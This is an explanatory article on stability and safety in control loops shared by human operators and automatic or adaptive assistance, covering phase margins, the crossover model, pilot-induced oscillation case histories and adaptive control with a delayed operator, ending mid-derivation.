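# Safety and stability of control loops shared by a human operator and an AI-assisted process

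## What is the loop, and what does a guarantee about it promise?

In a shared control loop, a human operator and an automatic component steer the same physical process, and both keep responding to what the process does. Examples include a pilot whose stick commands pass through a flight computer, a driver whose car nudges the wheel back towards the lane, a surgeon moving a robotic instrument, a person with diabetes who overrides an automatic insulin pump, and a technician at a chemical plant who sets valves on the advice of software. Engineers ask whether a disturbance dies away or grows (stability) and whether the process ever enters a condition that counts as failure (safety).

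The mathematics behind both questions is mature for machines alone, but including a person makes them difficult. Burden points out in *Provably-safe interventions for Human-Cyber-Physical Systems (HCPS)* that any intervention alters the sensorimotor loop, which runs from the senses through the nervous system to the hands and back through the machine. An aid that changes how a vehicle responds therefore also changes how the person steers it. Burden's examples of this going wrong include drivers who rely too much on safety features and pilot-induced oscillation, which is unwanted oscillation sustained by the pilot's own corrections.

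### The parts of the loop

For example, an operator might have to hold the water level in a tank at 1.6 metres. Water drains from the bottom at a steady rate and enters through a valve at the top. A float (the sensor) measures the level and a screen (the display) shows it. The operator compares the reading with the target and gives a command. The assistance adds to that command, changes it, or advises on it. A motor (the actuator) then turns the valve, the level moves, and the float measures the change. The tank, motor and float together make up the controlled process. The loop is closed because each command depends on the measured result of earlier commands. It would be open if the operator set the valve from a table of settings and never checked the level.

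Every part of the loop adds some lag. The effective delay is the total lag from when an error appears to when its correction takes effect.

A person can have roles in the loop other than issuing commands. Samad's *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* sorts applications into four templates, in which the person is part of the process under control, does part of the controller's work, works closely with a machine controller, or is one of several people in a loop with many agents. The insulin pump fits two of these templates, since the wearer's body is the process and the wearer also issues commands.

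### What the operator does, and what the assistance does

An operator in continuous control acts on the process without a break, as a driver does on a winding road. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this human-in-the-loop control and contrasts it with human-on-the-loop control, in which a person can override or intervene. In shared control, which lies between the two, the person and the machine act at the same time. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to build it. The designer can blend the two steering commands into one, or let both parties push on the same wheel so that each feels the other's force.

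The remaining role is supervision, which Sheridan's *Automation* divides into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The supervisor does no manual control for long periods, and then the loop through them suddenly closes. Sheridan and Verplank, in work on undersea robots, called this handover trading control, as opposed to sharing it.

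Abbink and colleagues exclude warnings and decision support from their definition of shared control, because such systems help only with perception and never complete the cycle from perception to action. That boundary is sensible for designing steering wheels but matters less for stability. When a technician acts on software's advice, and those actions change the readings behind the next piece of advice, the technician has closed a loop through the software. "Assistance" here therefore includes advice.

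Assistance also differs in where its rule comes from and whether the rule changes during use. Fixed assistance applies one rule throughout its service, so an engineer can analyse it once. An adaptive controller changes its parameters during operation in response to errors, which makes the parameters additional variables in the loop. Learned assistance takes its rule from data, usually as a neural network. A network frozen after training is a fixed rule, although nobody can write it down compactly. Learned assistance is also adaptive if the network continues training in service.

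Human operators also adapt. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) uses the mathematics of adaptive controllers to model a pilot adjusting to an aircraft with uncertain dynamics. If the AI assistance is adaptive too, it and the operator may be adjusting to each other through the process they both control.

### Feedback, gain and delay

Feedback means using the measured error to choose the correction. How well that works depends on how strong the correction is and how late it comes.

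Suppose the level in the tank swings up and down and the operator moves the valve to counter it. If a one-centimetre swing, after passing once round the loop through the float, the operator, the motor and the water, produces a three-centimetre correction, the loop's gain at that frequency is three. Gain usually falls as the swings get faster, because valves and water respond too slowly to follow them. The frequency at which gain falls to one is the crossover frequency, and it rises if the operator moves the valve further for the same swing.

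Lag can be measured in degrees, with 360 to a full oscillation. A correction that arrives 180 degrees late comes half an oscillation after it was needed, so the operator adds water while the tank is too full. If the gain is one at that same frequency, the oscillation sustains itself. Phase margin is 180 degrees minus the lag at the crossover frequency, where the gain is one. Gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the oscillation sustained itself. (Using these margins to judge stability assumes that the process is not itself unstable and that the gain crosses one only once.) The lecture notes *Stability margins* analyze a process that accumulates its input, as a tank does, and has two further lags of 1 and 0.1 seconds. With a baseline gain of one, its phase margin is about 45 degrees, and the loop stays stable until the gain reaches eleven. The University of Illinois'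 *Lecture 16C* gives 45 degrees as a rule of thumb for how much phase error a loop should tolerate.

A pure delay adds phase lag in proportion to frequency without changing the size of a swing. One second of delay adds about 29 degrees of lag at 0.5 radians per second (a swing lasting about 12.6 seconds) and 286 degrees at ten times that frequency. Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the crossover frequency gives the extra delay that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. *Delay and delay margin* gives the example of a loop with a phase margin of 100 degrees at 0.5 radians per second, which tolerates 3.49 seconds of extra delay. Multiplying the gain by ten moves the crossover to 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin only slightly, to 85 degrees, but the tolerable delay falls to 0.296 seconds. Adding half a second of human reaction time would therefore destabilise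 the higher-gain loop but not the original one.

### Stability and safety are different properties

Write x(t) for the state of the process at time t, meaning every quantity needed to predict what it does next; for the tank, that includes the level and the valve position. Write x* for the target state. The target is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

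In words, for any chosen distance, a process that starts close enough to the target x* stays within that distance of it. If x(t) also tends to x* over time, the target is asymptotically stable. For a process under continual disturbance, engineers often use another version of stability, taught by MIT OpenCourseWare, which requires every bounded input to produce a bounded output.

The failure set F contains the states that must never occur. The loop is safe from a given starting state if x(t) stays outside F for all t ≥ 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. In that tradition, safety requires that bad things never happen, and "liveness" requires that good things eventually happen. Asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

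Two versions of the tank show that neither property brings the other with it. Let the rim stand at 2.0 metres and let the outlet pump run dry below 0.2, so that failure means leaving that range. The first operator keeps winding the valve open for as long as the level is low and starts to close it too late. If e is the level's deviation from 1.6 metres, a simple model of this is

ë + 0.4ω ė + ω² e = 0,

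where dots mark rates of change and ω sets the pace. Every solution shrinks to zero, so the target is asymptotically stable. But start at rest one metre low, and the first overshoot is 0.53 metres. The level would crest at 2.13, and the tank spills on its way to a perfectly steady 1.6.

The second operator opens the valve fully when the level has dropped to 1.3 metres and shuts it at 1.9. If the open valve lets in more than drains away and the motor is quick, the level rises and falls indefinitely. However close to the 1.6-metre target it starts, it soon moves 0.3 metres away, so the target is not stable, yet nothing spills. Someone who asked only for bounded motion might call this tank stable too. The first tank shows that bounded motion does not prevent spilling unless the bound lies below the rim.

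To prove safety, engineers look for an invariant set, a set C that the process never leaves once inside: if x(0) is in C, then x(t) is in C for all t ≥ 0. C usually can't include every state outside F, because some of those states lead unavoidably into F. For example, a tank at 1.95 metres with the valve wide open and a slow motor has not spilled yet, but it will. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the similar example of a car approaching stopped traffic, where accelerating causes no immediate crash but may make one unavoidable. To check a candidate for C, engineers describe it with a smooth function h that is positive inside C, zero on its edge and negative outside. As Ames and colleagues recount, Nagumo showed in the 1940s that C is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the edge, provided that h has a non-zero slope there.

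*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a set which is asymptotically stable as a whole is necessarily invariant. A process that starts close enough to a stable target therefore stays safe, and the first tank spilled because it started too far away. A harder problem is that each property may be achievable separately when no single command achieves both, a possibility that *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) has to exclude by assumption. In *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) show that the conflict arises at the edge of the safe set. At every point there, a single command must both bring the process closer to its target, by a suitable measure of distance, and turn it inward. They proved that, under mild conditions near the target,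 such commands exist exactly when a single function can certify stability and safety together. Where no such function exists, some conflict is unavoidable, and designers commonly relax the stability requirement to keep the safety one.

### What a guarantee assumes about the operator

Every guarantee is an if–then statement. If the process obeys this model, if it starts in this set, and if the operator behaves in one of these ways, then the loop is stable, or safe. Bajcsy and Fisac make the structure explicit. In simplified notation, their largest safe set is

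Ω* is the set of initial states x(0) for which some assistance policy keeps the state x(t) outside F at all times t ≥ 0, whichever allowed behaviour the operator follows.

The designer chooses what counts as "allowed" human behavior, and the theorem no longer applies once a real person behaves outside that range. Many stability conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails the test may still be stable.

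The possible assumptions about the operator run from strong to weak:

1. An exact model. The designer writes down an equation for the operator, with numbers in it. This buys the most: phase margin, tolerable delay and the full course of every response. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* belongs here, and its proposers did check the model in experiments with human operators. The cost is that the result holds for the equation. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) objects that human actions are often unpredictable and fit poorly into known distributions or ordinary dynamical models.

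2. A model with bounded parameters. The form of the equation stays, but gain and delay may lie anywhere in stated ranges, and the guarantee covers the whole family. The price is caution. In the delay example above, a designer who must allow for half a second of extra delay cannot also permit the tenfold gain. A variant replaces ranges by probabilities. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) treats the driver as switching at random between modes, with driver models fitted to recorded traffic, and derives a condition under which disturbances do not amplify, in a statistical sense, from car to car. In its simulations, turning down the automation's effort improved comfort and left the driver more authority, and weakened stability. *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0* (2024) builds fatigue into the model in a similar way: a tired operator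 with a long control lag, on an unreliable radio link, makes its stability condition hard to meet.

3. Passivity. The designer assumes only that the operator never gives out more energy than he or she has received and stored. If the machine side is passive too, joining them cannot create energy, so an oscillation has nothing to grow on, whatever the operator's stiffness or skill. This suits a hand on a joystick that pushes back. It has no obvious meaning for a technician typing a number, and people have muscles, which supply energy whenever they choose.

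4. Bounded but otherwise arbitrary commands. The operator may do anything the controls physically permit, including the worst thing at the worst moment. A safety proof on this basis covers the startled, the confused and the malicious. It is also where pessimism costs most, since the assistance must then guard against acts that almost nobody would commit; Bajcsy and Fisac report that it often makes automation overly conservative even in ordinary interactions. Nor can it deliver convergence. An operator free to move the level up and down all day will keep it moving, and the most that anyone can prove is that it stays within limits.

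The four classes are ranked by how much the designer has to know about the operator, but they are not strictly nested. For example, an operator who responds in exact proportion after a fixed delay satisfies the exact model but violates passivity, because a late push can add energy to an oscillation.

Researchers disagree about how much a designer needs to know about the person. Burden holds that safe intervention requires validated predictive models of the person. *Weak Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems* (2018) formulates its design problem without a model of the human. The controller computes a set of acceptable actions and the person picks any of them, which still assumes that the person chooses from that set. Burden's requirement looks too strong as a general rule, since a component with the authority to restrict or replace commands, such as a safety filter, can in principle keep a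 process out of failure without predicting what the person will do. The requirement is more plausible where the person can overrule the assistance or where the aim is for the process to settle.

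## How can a human operator make a stable process unstable?

The strongest assumption on that list is an exact model of the operator. A famous example can be written on one line, and engineers can use it to calculate how a person who makes a reasonable correction to every error can destabilise a process that would settle if left alone.

Pilots have encountered this effect since the Wright brothers. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study requested by NASA, includes a flight recording from a T-38 jet trainer in January 1960. The aircraft's automatic damping system set off a small pitching motion while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the system off and tried to steady the nose by hand, and an oscillation of 1.2 cycles per second developed at once. It reached 5 g in each direction within about one cycle, then grew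 to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits, and ended when the pilot stopped steering.

### The crossover model

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) introduces the model through simple tracking experiments. A person watched an error on a cathode-ray tube and tried to remove it with a stiff stick, while an analogue computer simulated the controlled process.

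The operator's response depended on the process. When the stick set how fast the output moved, the operator moved the stick in proportion to the error, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. When the stick set the output's position directly, the operator (a different subject) moved it in proportion to the error accumulated over time. When the stick set only the output's acceleration, which is much harder to control, the operator responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds.

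Operator and process together, however, came out much the same each time. Write Yp for the operator's response to an error and Yc for the process's response to a command. At frequencies near crossover,

Yp(s) · Yc(s) ≈ ωc · e^(−τs) / s.

Dividing by s represents accumulation over time, as when a tank fills. The factor e^(−τs) is a pure delay of τ seconds, called the effective delay, and ωc is the crossover frequency. Whatever the process, people adjust how they control it until the whole loop behaves roughly like a tank whose valve responds after a delay.

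Practised operators are good at compensating for changes in the sensitivity of the process. If a designer doubles it, they roughly halve their own gain, and the crossover frequency ωc ends up where it was. Delay is harder to compensate for, because operators who have to anticipate, as with the acceleration stick, take longer to respond, and skill cannot remove the lag in the machine.

The stability limit follows in a few lines. Take a swing of frequency ω. Accumulation multiplies its size by ωc/ω, which equals one when ω = ωc, and makes it 90 degrees late. The pure delay adds ωτ radians of lag. At crossover the total lag is therefore 90 degrees plus ωc·τ radians, which leaves:

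phase margin = 90° − ωc·τ · (180°/π).

The margin reaches zero when ωc·τ = π/2, or about 1.57, and above that value oscillations grow. Stability depends only on this product, so a delay has the same effect whether it arises in the operator's nerves, a computer or a hydraulic actuator. The speed of the process does not matter in itself either: an operator can overcorrect a slow chemical plant with a few adjustments a day.

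Suppose ωc is 3 radians per second and τ is 0.3 seconds. The table shows what happens if the delay grows by 0.15 seconds, if the operator's gain rises by 25% (which raises ωc by 25%), or both.

| Change | ωc (rad/s) | τ (s) | ωc·τ | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 38° |
| 0.15 s more delay | 3.00 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 13° |
| 25% more gain | 3.75 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 26° |
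| Both | 3.75 | 0.45 | 1.69 | −7° |

Either change alone leaves the loop stable, although with 13 degrees of margin it rings for some time after each disturbance. Because gain and delay multiply, the two changes together reduce the margin by 45 degrees, which makes the loop unstable. The separate losses, 26 and 13 degrees, add up to only about the original margin. The unstable loop oscillates with a period of about 1.8 seconds, and each cycle is about a fifth larger than the last. An operator who reacts to the growing error by correcting harder raises ωc again and makes the oscillation grow faster.

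Real operators keep only a small phase margin. McRuer and Krendel report, among other measurements, a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second with a delay of 0.18 seconds for a stick that sets speed, and 3.25 radians per second with a delay of 0.33 seconds for a stick that sets acceleration. The formula gives margins of about 41 and 29 degrees, both below the 45-degree rule of thumb. The data came from highly motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention. The margin also shrank towards zero as the movements they had to follow became slower.

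In every recording, the operator's output differed from the equation's prediction by small irregular movements, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant. They found that the remnant grows with the size of the error and is larger when the operator has to anticipate. They think its most likely source is random variation in the operator's gain or timing.

The remnant matters more for starting an oscillation than for sustaining one. Some remnant persists even when there is no target to follow and no disturbance, so a loop with a small stability margin always has something to start it oscillating. Once the oscillation is established, according to the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), the remnant consists of faster harmonics that mostly die out on their way round the loop, so the linear part of the pilot's behaviour sustains the motion.

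The model is also inaccurate far from the crossover frequency, and it describes operators who respond only to the error. People who can see where the target is heading also act in advance. *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much that helps. The 44 subjects each had 40 one-minute trials, in which they used a steering wheel to make a dot follow a moving line on a screen. The simulated process between wheel and dot was stable. In the group that saw only the line's current position, the dot went beyond the edge of the screen in 68 of 440 trials. In the group that saw the line's path one second ahead, this happened in 18.

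Practice also helped. Without preview, the group lost the dot 18 times in its first five rounds of trials and three times in its last five. Even excluding trials with a lost dot, the group's average error in the first five rounds was 1.11 screen units, while leaving the wheel centred would have given an error of at least 0.96 on each trial. The subjects' steering took the dot off the edge of the screen, since the dot would have stayed in the middle with the wheel centred. This doesn't prove that the loop was unstable in the mathematical sense, because one large clumsy movement could also lose the dot.

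### Three categories of oscillation

McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, proposed a set of categories for pilot-induced oscillations (PIOs), and the National Research Council used three:

- **Category I, linear.** Pilot and aircraft both respond roughly in proportion, and neither changes during the event. The crossover calculation applies.
- **Category II, rate- or position-limited.** The aircraft responds in proportion except that a control surface has reached its maximum speed or travel.
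- **Category III, strongly nonlinear.** The aircraft's response or the pilot's behaviour switches during the event, so the loop needs one description before the switch and another after it.

Many Category I oscillations are harmless. When Saab tested its J-35 fighter in 1960, pilots had 15 oscillation incidents, seven of them on a pilot's first flight in the type. The National Research Council treats these as a by-product of learning. The pilot has not yet found the right gain, lets go of the stick when the aircraft starts to oscillate, and with practice stops causing it. The other eight incidents happened on later flights, so some pilots were evidently still adapting after their first.

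Practice does not cure a Category I oscillation caused by excessive lag in the aircraft. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) compares two flight-tested configurations that were almost identical, except that one had extra lag at high frequencies. With a pilot who responds in simple proportion to pitch, the configuration without the extra lag would become unstable at 6.17 radians per second, and the one with it at 3.54. On the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable), test pilots rated the first configuration 2, 2 and 3 and the second 8, 10 and 8. They also experienced several PIOs in the second.

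### How a rate limit adds lag

The hydraulic actuator that moves a control surface has a top speed, V. To follow a sinusoidal command of amplitude A and frequency ω, the surface must reach a speed of ωA. The limit has no effect as long as ωA is less than V. The pilot reaches it only by moving the stick further or faster, as pilots do when something is going wrong.

When the command asks for much more than V, the surface runs at full speed in one direction until the command, already on its way back, crosses it. Then it reverses. A smooth wave goes in and a triangular one comes out. In a quarter of a cycle the surface can travel no further than πV/(2ω), and a little trigonometry gives the lag between the two peaks:

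lag = arccos( πV / (2ωA) ).

The formula holds when the command requires at least about 1.9 times the top speed. When it requires twice the top speed, the lag is 38 degrees, as much as the entire margin in the worked example. At three times the top speed, the lag is 58 degrees.

A control surface that can't keep up with a command also moves less than commanded (about 64% as much when the command requires twice the surface's top speed). This lowers the loop's gain, which partly compensates for the lag, so a pilot with plenty of stability margin may pass through a rate limit without trouble. The danger is greatest for a pilot who was already controlling tightly, or who moves the stick further to make up for the weaker response.

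The National Research Council worked through a case in which a pilot flies a well-behaved aircraft on a precise task, with about 25 degrees of phase margin. Making the pilot's inputs 10 to 20% larger can push the actuator past its limit and use up the whole margin. The effect is the same as suddenly adding 0.12 seconds of delay to an aircraft whose own delay was about 0.1 seconds. This is the "cliff" that test pilots describe, where an aircraft that was handling well suddenly stops doing so.

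In some older hydraulic controls, the stick stiffened when the actuator reached its maximum speed, which warned the pilot. In fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer and electrical signals connect the stick to the control surfaces, so the pilot feels nothing at this limit unless the designers add an artificial cue. Nearly all recorded severe pilot-induced oscillations (PIOs) show this rate limiting. In 1997, the National Research Council called the process poorly documented, and it was still unclear whether rate limiting usually starts the oscillation or worsens one that has already begun.

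A test of the F-14 fighter shows how abruptly instability can begin. Engineers wanted to know whether pilots could refuel in flight on a backup control system that moved the tail surfaces at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35. They expected trouble from the rate limit, so they approached the tanker in stages. Handling was excellent to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, the aircraft began to pitch violently. It was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees before the probe came free.

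Instruments on a later flight that went wrong in a similar way showed that the pilot's stick movements tripled in the seconds before contact. The pilot had been keeping formation with the tanker's fuselage to within feet, but over the last two or three feet aimed at the basket itself to within inches. The gradual approach had therefore tested a loop with lower gain than the one that failed.

### Triggers, and two accidents

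An aircraft can have a thin stability margin for years without anyone noticing. Severe PIOs usually need a trigger, an event that changes the loop or requires sudden tight control. One trigger can set off another, and each may come from outside the aircraft (a gust, ice on the wings, the threat of a collision), from the aircraft itself (a failure, a change of control mode, even a loose seat) or from the pilot, whose gain rises under stress.

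A pilot's corrections sustained an oscillation during testing of the Boeing 777, although none of the first five test pilots had had difficulty with the landing. In July 1994 the automatic speedbrakes pitched the nose down just after touchdown. The pilot pulled back, the aircraft responded too strongly, and the pilot pushed forward again. The oscillation lasted three cycles, until the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel met the runway. Engineers later asked a pilot to hold an exact nose angle on the runway, and a small oscillation appeared without a speedbrake upset, which showed that the upset was a trigger and not the underlying weakness. They traced the oscillation to an element of the control law that accumulated error, and largely cured the problem by reducing that element's gain at touchdown from 8 to 3.

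Software can also trigger instability by changing how strongly the aircraft responds. Many fly-by-wire systems respond gently to small stick movements, for precision, and more steeply to larger ones. If the slope triples beyond some stick position a, a movement of 4/3 a produces twice the response of a movement of a, so its average gain is 1.5 times the original. That increase uses up the whole of a pilot's gain margin of 1.5, which is typical of demanding tasks.

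The crash of a YF-22, a prototype of the F-22 fighter, combined such a change with rate limiting. On 25 April 1992 the pilot was making a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for photographs. The National Research Council gives the sequence from flight data:

1. The pilot began to climb away, selected afterburner and raised the landing gear.
2. Raising the gear switched the flight computer to steeper pitch commands. The engine nozzles, which can tilt to help turn the aircraft, were active, and this made the commands steeper still. Engineers had not designed or analysed that combination for slow flight near the ground.
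3. Small stick movements now drove the tail surfaces almost to their maximum speed of 60 degrees per second.
4. At about 40 feet the aircraft began to pitch up and down at 0.67 cycles per second. After four or five oscillations it struck the runway. The pilot got out safely.

The numbers fit the triangular wave described above. A surface that reverses at that frequency and always moves at 60 degrees per second would reach about 22 degrees either side of centre, and the recorded peaks were about 20. The tail was moving at its maximum rate for nearly the whole event. The pilot at first believed something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. Pilots in a ground simulator could not reproduce the oscillation afterwards, which suggests that simulators are an unreliable way to find such problems.

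Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen, another fly-by-wire fighter, had already suffered a PIO on a landing approach before a second aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm in 1993. Saab engineers Kullberg and Elgcrona, whose account the National Research Council reproduces, describe a pilot who rolled briskly to wings level to accelerate in front of the crowd. The command took the control surfaces to their travel limit and, shortly afterwards, to their speed limit. When the aircraft rolled further than expected, the pilot reversed the stick, which required full travel and full speed at once. The automatic stabilisation relied on the same surfaces, so it stopped working. The nose rose steeply and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

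According to their analysis, the delay between stick and pitch response rose from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. For a pilot whose own delay is 0.2 seconds, the crossover model suggests that the loop would stay stable up to a crossover frequency of about 5.2 radians per second, or one swing every 1.2 seconds, before the limit took effect. Afterwards, it would stay stable only up to about 1.6 radians per second, or one swing every four seconds. The pilot would have had to discover this and slow down to less than a third of the previous pace within six seconds. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the aircraft's stabilisation was still working.

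The National Research Council counts this as a coupling event, although the aircraft diverged instead of oscillating. A test that checks only for repeated swings could therefore miss the same underlying fault.

### Coupling through the pilot's body

The crossover model covers deliberate corrections, but a person in a vibrating cockpit also moves the controls involuntarily. These movements involve no decision or reaction time. In one helicopter test, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay produced a clear PIO tendency when pilots hovered beside a moving vehicle. The National Research Council suspected that movement passing through the pilot's body to the stick may have contributed more than the delay.

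The collective, a lever at a helicopter pilot's left side, raises and lowers the rotor's thrust. If the cockpit vibrates vertically, the pilot's arm shakes the lever, and the resulting changes in thrust shake the cockpit. This "collective bounce" has caused several accidents. In *A Closed Loop Experiment of Collective Bounce Aeroelastic Rotorcraft-Pilot Coupling*, Masarati, Quaranta and colleagues (2014) set out to produce it under controlled conditions.

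Researchers tested three engineers with simulator experience and one professional pilot, a former helicopter test pilot, in a moving-base flight simulator at the University of Liverpool. The simulated helicopter could only rise and fall, and its cockpit could vibrate on a spring. Each subject tried to hold a set height against a marked column while the researchers raised the gearing, which is the change in thrust for a given lever movement.

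The choice of gearing came from the model. A trained pilot soon compensates for a more sensitive lever, so the deliberate part of the loop hardly changes. This adaptation, which keeps the loop stable in the crossover model, does not correct for the involuntary shaking of the pilot's arm, so the contribution of the shaking grows in direct proportion to the gearing.

The control loop became unstable with all four subjects in some configurations. The oscillations mostly appeared between about 2.5 and 4 cycles per second, even when the researchers set the cockpit's own vibration near 6. The subjects' arms, not the simulated structure, therefore determined the frequency. In one recording, the oscillation stopped when the pilot let go of the lever.

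Near its natural frequency, the pilot's arm lags behind the cockpit by an extra quarter of a cycle, so the additional thrust pushes the aircraft in the direction it is already moving. Every cycle adds energy, like well-timed pushes on a swing. The energy comes from the rotor, so the arm can contribute to the instability even if it behaves only as a weight on a damped spring.

The subjects differed a great deal in the gearing at which they became unstable. With the cockpit vibrating at 3.5 cycles per second, the three engineers became unstable at roughly two to three times the reference gearing, and the professional pilot only at about seven times. At 2.5 cycles per second, the pilot became unstable below the reference gearing, at a lower gearing than any of the others. Masarati and colleagues suggest that training explains the pilot's result at 3.5 and that the pilot's unusual height may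 explain the result at 2.5. What the subject was doing also mattered. One subject stayed stable to well over twice the gearing after switching from the marked column to the horizon to judge height. In another case, an oscillation started just as an unexpected alarm distracted the subject.

Friction in the lever reduced the problem but did not remove it. This exploratory experiment had only four subjects, so it can't show how common such differences are, but it does show that representing all pilots with one set of numbers is risky. The published arm model used to plan the tests predicted instability at much lower gearings than most subjects needed to become unstable. Yet the professional's result with the slow vibration shows that a design at its normal setting could still be unsafe for a particular person.

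### Is the pilot to blame?

The name "pilot-induced oscillation" suggests that the pilot causes the instability, and some evidence supports this. The aircraft is usually stable until the pilot takes the controls and often becomes stable again when the pilot lets go. After an accident, investigators can generally find a sequence of inputs that would have saved the aircraft. Accident reports have therefore often listed pilot error as the cause.

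The National Research Council's committee replaced "pilot-induced" with "pilot-involved" and adopted the broader term "aircraft-pilot coupling" to remove the presumption that the pilot is to blame. It judged that most severe events result from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, especially in the flight control system, which mislead the pilot into making things worse. A sequence of inputs that would save the aircraft is easy to find in analysis on the ground, but the pilot usually cannot work it out in flight. Releasing the controls is not a solution either when the aircraft is 40 feet above a runway or attached to a tanker. *Investigating the PIO-Susceptibility of the F-4C*, a Cranfield report on methods for predicting PIO, also holds that the pilot is an essential element of the event but "cannot be made responsible".

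In April 1995, an Airbus A320 approaching Washington in gusty wind rolled from side to side for 30 seconds, by up to about 15 degrees. The captain reported a roll of 30 degrees that nobody had commanded. The flight recorder showed that the control surfaces had worked normally and that the captain had made 12 large, rapid sidestick movements, most of them as far as the stick would go. This evidence alone suggests that the captain was responsible for the rolling.

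But there had been about ten similar incidents with other A320s, all in gusty wind and at the same flap setting. Airbus had already written new software that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements at that setting, but regulators had not made it compulsory and this aircraft did not have it. After airlines installed the software, they reported no further problems. Accident records rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment, since only the aircraft had changed and the pilots were the same sort of people as before.

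Almost every fly-by-wire aircraft up to 1997, from the Space Shuttle to the Boeing 777, had at least one such event during its development. These events involved many different, highly skilled pilots, who are unlikely to have all made the same mistake by chance.

Pilots also contribute to these incidents. Seven of the J-35 incidents involved pilots new to the aircraft, and five pilots landed the 777 without trouble before one could not. The YF-22 accident also had a human cause, since test procedures required the tilting nozzles to be off at low altitude and the test team had left them on. Gain and delay count equally in the crossover formula, so it cannot be used to decide whether the pilot or the vehicle is at fault. The better argument for faulting the vehicle is practical. A designer can shorten a filter, fit a faster actuator or soften a command, but a pilot's reaction time is more or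 less fixed and a frightened pilot will pull harder.

Efforts to perfect an aircraft's handling have sometimes created coupling problems between aircraft and pilot that nobody recognised until later, according to the National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* (1997). Engineers have since developed many criteria for predicting PIO, but Bachelder and Aponso, in *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, still find no reliable quantitative method for estimating its likelihood.

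## Does the loop stay stable when the assistance adapts?

Suppose an operator and an automatic corrector act on the same error, and each removes 120% of it at every step. With only one of them acting, the correction overshoots a little but the error still shrinks. Each step multiplies it by −0.2, so an error of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4. Together they remove 240%, so each step multiplies the error by −1.4, and 10 becomes −14, then 19.6. Testing the operator and the corrector separately would not reveal this instability.

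If the operator and the assistance act at the same time, removing fractions a and b of the error at each step, the error dies away only when a + b is between 0 and 2. If they take turns, the loop can settle even when a + b is greater than 2, because the second acts on the error left by the first. For example, if the first leaves an error of −2 and the second corrects by 1.2 times that error, 0.4 remains.

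An engineer can choose a fixed b small enough to keep the loop stable when the operator's a is added. Adaptive assistance changes b during operation, and the operator may be changing a at the same time. A persistent error can lead both the operator and the assistance to correct harder, although neither measures a + b.

### An adaptive controller without an operator

Model reference adaptive control is a long-established way to build assistance that adjusts itself. Take a process with one state x that obeys ẋ = f·x + u, where u is the command to the actuator and the designer does not know f. The method has three parts:

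1. **A reference model** describes how the designer would like the process to respond to a command c. A simple choice is ẋr = −k·xr + k·c, which approaches c at a pace set by k.
2. **The tracking error** e = x − xr is the gap between the real process and the reference model.
3. **The parameter update** changes the controller's gain. The controller applies u = −ĝ·x + k·c and adjusts ĝ at the rate γ·x·e, where γ is the learning rate. If x is positive and above the reference, ĝ rises and pushes x down harder.

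The process would match the reference model exactly if ĝ equalled g* = f + k, but nobody knows f. To prove stability anyway, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. Here it is

V = e²/2 + (ĝ − g*)²/(2γ).

The terms containing the unknown f cancel in the rate of change of V, leaving V̇ = −k·e². V never rises, so the tracking error and the error in the gain both stay bounded, whatever f is and however fast the controller learns.

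Engineers use Barbalat's lemma to show that e also shrinks to zero. This step requires the reference state xr to be bounded. It is bounded if the commands are fixed in advance and kept within limits, because a stable reference model gives a bounded response to a bounded command. The process then follows the reference model even if the gain ĝ never reaches g*.

### Why a delayed operator breaks the argument

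When an operator watches the process, the command c depends on x as it was a moment ago. Since x is the sum of xr and e, the reference model's past state feeds back into it through the operator. The reference model is stable on its own, but this delayed feedback may make it unstable.

If the reference diverges, the Lyapunov argument still holds. The tracking error stays bounded, so the controller makes the process diverge too.

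Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions* (2017), worked out when this happens. They describe the operator by linear equations with an internal state ξ and a delay τ:

ξ̇(t) = Ah·ξ(t) + Bh·θ(t − τ)

c(t) = Ch·ξ(t) + Dh·θ(t − τ)

Here θ = r − Eh·x is the error the operator sees, r is the target, and the capital letters are fixed matrices. The reference model is ẋr = Ar·xr + Br·c. Stacking xr and ξ into one vector φ gives

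φ̇(t) = A0·φ(t) + Aτ·φ(t − τ) + bounded terms.

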